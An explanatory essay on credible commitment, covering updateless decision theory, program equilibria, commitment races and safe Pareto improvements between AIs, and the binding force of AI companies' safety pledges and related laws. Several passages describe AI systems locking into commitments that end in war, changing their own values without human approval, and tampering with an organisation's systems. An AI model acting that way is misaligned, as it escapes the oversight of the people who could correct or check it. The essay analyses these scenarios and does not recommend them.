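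Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, is the best-known attempt at such a theory. A policy specifies what to do for each possible observation. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its beliefs before it saw the evidence, and then follows it. Suppose the hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000 and the driver judges people correctly 99 per cent of the time. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or about $989,000. A policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. So the updateless agent pays, even though by then it knows it is safe.

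Gauthier's test also requires the hitchhiker to pay, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. The two views can differ when the outcome depends on luck. In another of his harvest examples, I get 5 if my neighbour and I work alone. If she helps me and I help her in return, I get 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4. If I am unlucky, an updateless agent in my place would still keep the promise to help, because that policy was the best one in advance. Under Gauthier's test, I would break it, because I would have done better to promise nothing. My neighbour can foresee this. She gets 9 by working alone, 10 if I am sure to return her help, and 0 if she helps and I don't. A promise that I will keep only when I am lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, so she works alone.

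Gauthier once held something close to the updateless view, and he knew that giving it up had this cost. He changed his mind because of cases in which a threat fails. The person who made the threat then knows that making it was a mistake, and carrying it out anyway would mean disregarding that knowledge.

Parfit (2001) made the same point from the victim's side. In his example, you keep threatening to set off a bomb to make me your slave. I train myself to ignore threats, which is a good plan because you can usually see what I am disposed to do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If I follow the plan and ignore this threat, we both die.

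The general objection is that an updateless agent relies too heavily on its early beliefs. In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to develop a closely related theory, replied that such an agent learns as much as anyone and responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but did not think this answered the objection, because the earlier self still has to choose which discoveries should change the agent's behaviour before it knows much. If the agent lets its actions depend on what others do, it can avoid some clashes, but others may exploit it. Soto argued that no rule can settle this choice independently of the agent's initial beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

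### Programs that read each other

The hitchhiker has to rely on the driver's skill at reading faces, but a computer program can show another program exactly how it will decide by disclosing its code, provided that the same code will actually run.

Suppose two players each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both programs cooperate, each player gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, its player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more if their program defects, whatever the other program does, so two programs that can't read each other's code should both defect.

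When programs play a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be stable even in a single round if each program can read the other's code before it moves. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If the second player submits the same program, both players get 3 points. If the second player submits anything else, the first program defects, and the second player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this arrangement a program equilibrium in 2004.

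Exact matching is fragile because an extra space or a differently named variable makes two programs defect against each other, even if they would otherwise behave identically. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

Later versions depend on what the other program will do, rather than how its code is written. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will both find the proof and cooperate rather than wait for each other forever.

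Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate outright. Every simulation above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates, and so loses out, only 1 per cent of the time.

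These programs work well when the players agree on what counts as cooperation. Agreeing is harder when they have to divide something, because each may have its own idea of a fair share.

### Committing too soon

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will make threats whenever they expect threats to work, and will give in to any threat they believe, however it came about. The first to commit therefore has a large advantage. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

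Who commits first depends on what each agent knows, not on when it acts. An agent that works out its opponent's commitment before making its own has in effect committed second. Thinking carefully about the opponent is therefore risky, and each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of which demands count as bullying, and when they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

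People seldom fight such wars, but Kokotajlo did not find this very reassuring, because software can bind itself by changing its own code and may be able to prove more easily that it has done so. He was not certain that the problem was big.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave a simpler example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a conflict would destroy all of it. Each side then gets nothing, although it could have had 40 by asking for only 40.

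The other side may not find out about a commitment for years. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, later known in the West as Dead Hand. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, it was meant to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check for contact with the high command. If it detected explosions and found no contact, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to retaliate. Because the system left little for anyone to reconsider, it gave Soviet leaders a way to make the kind of threat that Gauthier thought no rational agent could sincerely make.

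But a system like this deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and Moscow kept it secret. Western newspaper readers learned of it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Even while secret, it may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm, since they knew retaliation did not depend on their acting at once.

The AIs could avoid the conflict if both made their demands conditional. Each would commit to 60 per cent unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would settle for 40. But if one AI knows that the other will back down, it can safely commit to 60 unconditionally. Each would prefer the other to be the flexible one, so both may keep their demands unconditional, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out.

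The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes penalties that grow with the overlap between two sides' demands. Each side commits to a share of a resource before looking at the other's commitment. If the demands overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand left over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. This helps only when the sides already roughly agree. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 and only 6 per cent is lost, but if both demand 60 per cent, each ends up with 20 and 60 per cent is lost.

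The author had also argued that agents are under no real pressure to hurry, because they can refuse to look at each other until they have committed. Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might benefit from making an exception for opponents who committed without knowing that it would yield to them. If agents do make that exception, rigid demands can still succeed.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, and ideally all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. These changes aim to make conflict less destructive without resolving the dispute over shares. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two AIs bargain over influence on a successor's values. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80, and the second will set off a doomsday device if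 they can't agree. They could instead submit programs that make the same demands but include a clause ruling out the device if talks fail and the other program has the same clause. They would still fight for control, but the losses would be smaller.

Another example is a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI expects others to threaten something it values. It could come to care just as much about something harmless, such as whether a certain painting survives, and give in to threats against the painting exactly as readily as to the original threats. If the painting is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener will target it instead. The threatener's bargaining position stays about the same, but if the AI doesn't give in and the threatener carries out the threat, the painting is destroyed rather than the thing the AI originally valued.

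Making conflict less harmful can encourage larger demands. Suppose each side can demand 40 or 60 of the 100, and they clash if both demand 60. If a clash leaves both with nothing, demanding 60 is better on average than demanding 40 only if the chance that the other side demands 60 is below one in three. If a safe Pareto improvement lets each side keep 30 after a clash, demanding 60 is better as long as that chance is below two in three. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part in such an improvement only if doing so does not lead the other side to demand more. How agents could establish this is still an open question.

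The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but worries that earlier commitments could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any human. But no human could then check whether the AI was right that the exception applied.

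## Judging the safety pledges of AI companies and governments

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or promise believable. One is to sink costs, which means spending resources up front that can't be recovered whatever happens later, as when a state mobilises its troops early in a crisis. The other is to tie hands, which requires no spending up front but exposes the leader to a penalty for backing down, as when voters would punish a leader for breaking a public promise.

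Suppose an AI company expects to lose 10 by holding back a dangerous model. It has promised to hold such models back, but the loss of trust from breaking the promise would be worth only 4, so it releases the model. If that loss were worth 12, it would keep the promise. Now suppose it made no promise but spent 12 on safety research last year. The spending shows that it cares about safety, but the money is gone whether or not it releases the model, so it still releases it, unless the research has changed how much it would lose by holding back.

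A company gives up almost nothing by publishing a safety pledge, so the pledge's force depends on what the company would lose by dropping it. Many of these pledges are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met, such as a model reaching a given capability. The oldest is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

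### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version, from September 2023, used levels of capability as triggers. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If Anthropic could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

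The triggers turned out to be vague. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company had activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, as a precaution in May 2025.

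Anthropic wrote its own safety policy, ran the tests, judged the results and later relaxed the rules, though each change may have been sensible. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

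No deposit or fine backed the promise, so breaking it put only Anthropic's reputation at risk, while keeping it could have done the company far more harm. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the next levels implied protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and that the company's leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years. He saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down just as much. The risk to Anthropic's reputation was probably too small to hold it to the promise, like the penalties many Philippine savers chose.

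Anthropic could also release itself, since under version 2 its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that elects some of the board's members. The policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research group on AI governance. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. That could easily happen in a close race, so the promise to pause depended on what rivals did long before Anthropic dropped it.

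### Why the company dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause even if rivals did not. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, ambiguous thresholds made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had not made rivals stop, and if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Third, no single firm could build some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

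Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted the company's assessment of risk. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think anyone made an unreasonable judgment. He also argues that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help, the same loss of flexibility that worried Strotz.

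The pressure he describes arises because the company that decides whether the trigger has been met also bears the consequences. One remedy is to make an unwelcome finding less burdensome for the company, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone else decide, but according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic considers broad outside review infeasible for now because no well-established organisations exist to do it.

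Karnofsky thinks the policy never bound Anthropic irrevocably, although he accepts that the company is responsible for giving that impression. He worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue if others were rushing ahead, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

Critics replied that Anthropic employees had told them many times that the policy did bind the company, and that they should hold the company to account. They said some people had chosen jobs because of the promise. They also argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if its leaders can rewrite the promise whenever a pause looks unwise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on the promise.

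Both sides may be right about what they heard. Someone deciding whether to rely on such a pledge should judge it by its text, including the footnote with the escape clause, and by who can amend it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and later came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

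### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, what protects against misuse and how much risk remains. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It still promises to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do, but it has turned the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

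The roadmap is a soft commitment. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff, and thinks people try harder for a goal they can reach. He credits the old policy with one such success, the filters that stop users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of the new goals almost three months early when it finished an automated system in October for finding ways around those filters. But Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress.

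Four revisions followed within five months. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the company's trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same structure and repeats that the company cannot commit alone to the industry-wide recommendations.

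The Risk Reports have disclosed bad news. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one finding from the August report, an eleven-month filter gap. The same report raised its estimate of the risk of AI models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). These disclosures support Karnofsky's claim that a company will report more frankly when a bad finding does not force it to stop. But the filter gap, a serious lapse in a safeguard the company had promised to maintain, led mainly to bad publicity.

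A harder test came in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report that relies on second-hand accounts, says Anthropic changed its stock market listing documents to state that it "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI research, rather than that it "may imminently meet" it. Under version 3.4, meeting that threshold calls for security research, fuller records of the company's AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and a Risk Report reviewed by at least one outsider. It does not call for a pause, whereas the nearest equivalent threshold in version 2 implied the security against states that Karnofsky thought unachievable without a pause.

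On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself, Techkoll reports. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised a statement of the same date that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the decision to drop the pause, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Dropping the promise therefore damaged Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but not enough to stop the listing.

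Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can't recover those weeks, so the delay is some evidence that it will give up time for safety, but it doesn't oblige the company to delay the model after that. It is also hard for outsiders to measure how much the company lost. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

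Amodei added a pledge that, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders can't check.

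### What other companies and governments have promised

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

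The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are also poor evidence of conduct. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because many made no such models and passed automatically.

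It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The companies that signed first scored an average of 69 per cent and the second group 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for breaking the commitments.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, made a promise that is easier to check. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had done so by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's framework was a draft, and the company missed its own deadline for replacing it. Williams and Freund also counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, but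 their count was not limited to the Seoul signatories.

Signatories of the Seoul text also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The agreement has no penalty, so the eight companies without a framework lost nothing under it.

Governments have risked even less. The declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) include no penalty for a state that ignores them. They consist largely of shared aims and plans to cooperate, so it would often be hard to tell whether a government had broken its word.

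The White House accord of September 2026 follows the same pattern. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories left room for later legislation, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord creates no legal duties for now.

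### Making a pledge harder to drop

A law can add a penalty and an outside judge to a pledge that had neither, and three laws do this for the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers.

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
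| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. But the company chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore be fined for breaking its current framework but not for replacing it with a weaker one. The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

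The law may not cover the pledge people have in mind. Anthropic, for example, meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, so it could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

The EU comes closer to an enforceable pause. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These companies write the test for what is acceptable, but the Commission can question how they apply it.

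Legislators can release companies from these obligations. In the United States, Congress could override the state laws, and Lotz describes a continuing dispute over whether it should. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

A company can also give some power over its decisions to people who don't profit from breaking the pledge, much as a government delegates to a central bank. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The Trust and the board must also both approve any Risk Report in which the company justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to the risk rivals already create. But under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Since the listing, those shareholders have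 included members of the public who may care mainly about the share price.

Since a reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, but the board can override the committee by changing its members. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all of the foundation's board also sat on the board of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware provide an outside check, because OpenAI accepted conditions from both so that they would not oppose the reorganisation.

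Neither arrangement removes the fear of falling behind, but a pledge that depends on what rivals do might. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show when this could work, with pausing as cooperation and racing as defection. Suppose the first company pledges to pause only as long as the second does, but the second can race in secret for a share *t* of the period before the first finds out and races too. The second company gets 5 while it races alone and 1 afterwards, an average of 5*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + 4*t*. It would get 3 by pausing, so it does better to cheat if *t* is above one half. The pledge therefore works only if the first company discovers cheating before the period is half over.

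Karnofsky doubts that the real AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If such a company prefers everyone racing to everyone pausing, a conditional pledge gives it no reason to stop.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. No one has yet committed to the proposal.

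A number would be a clearer trigger than "dramatic acceleration", but it has to measure the right thing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate and released the company's own figures. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.
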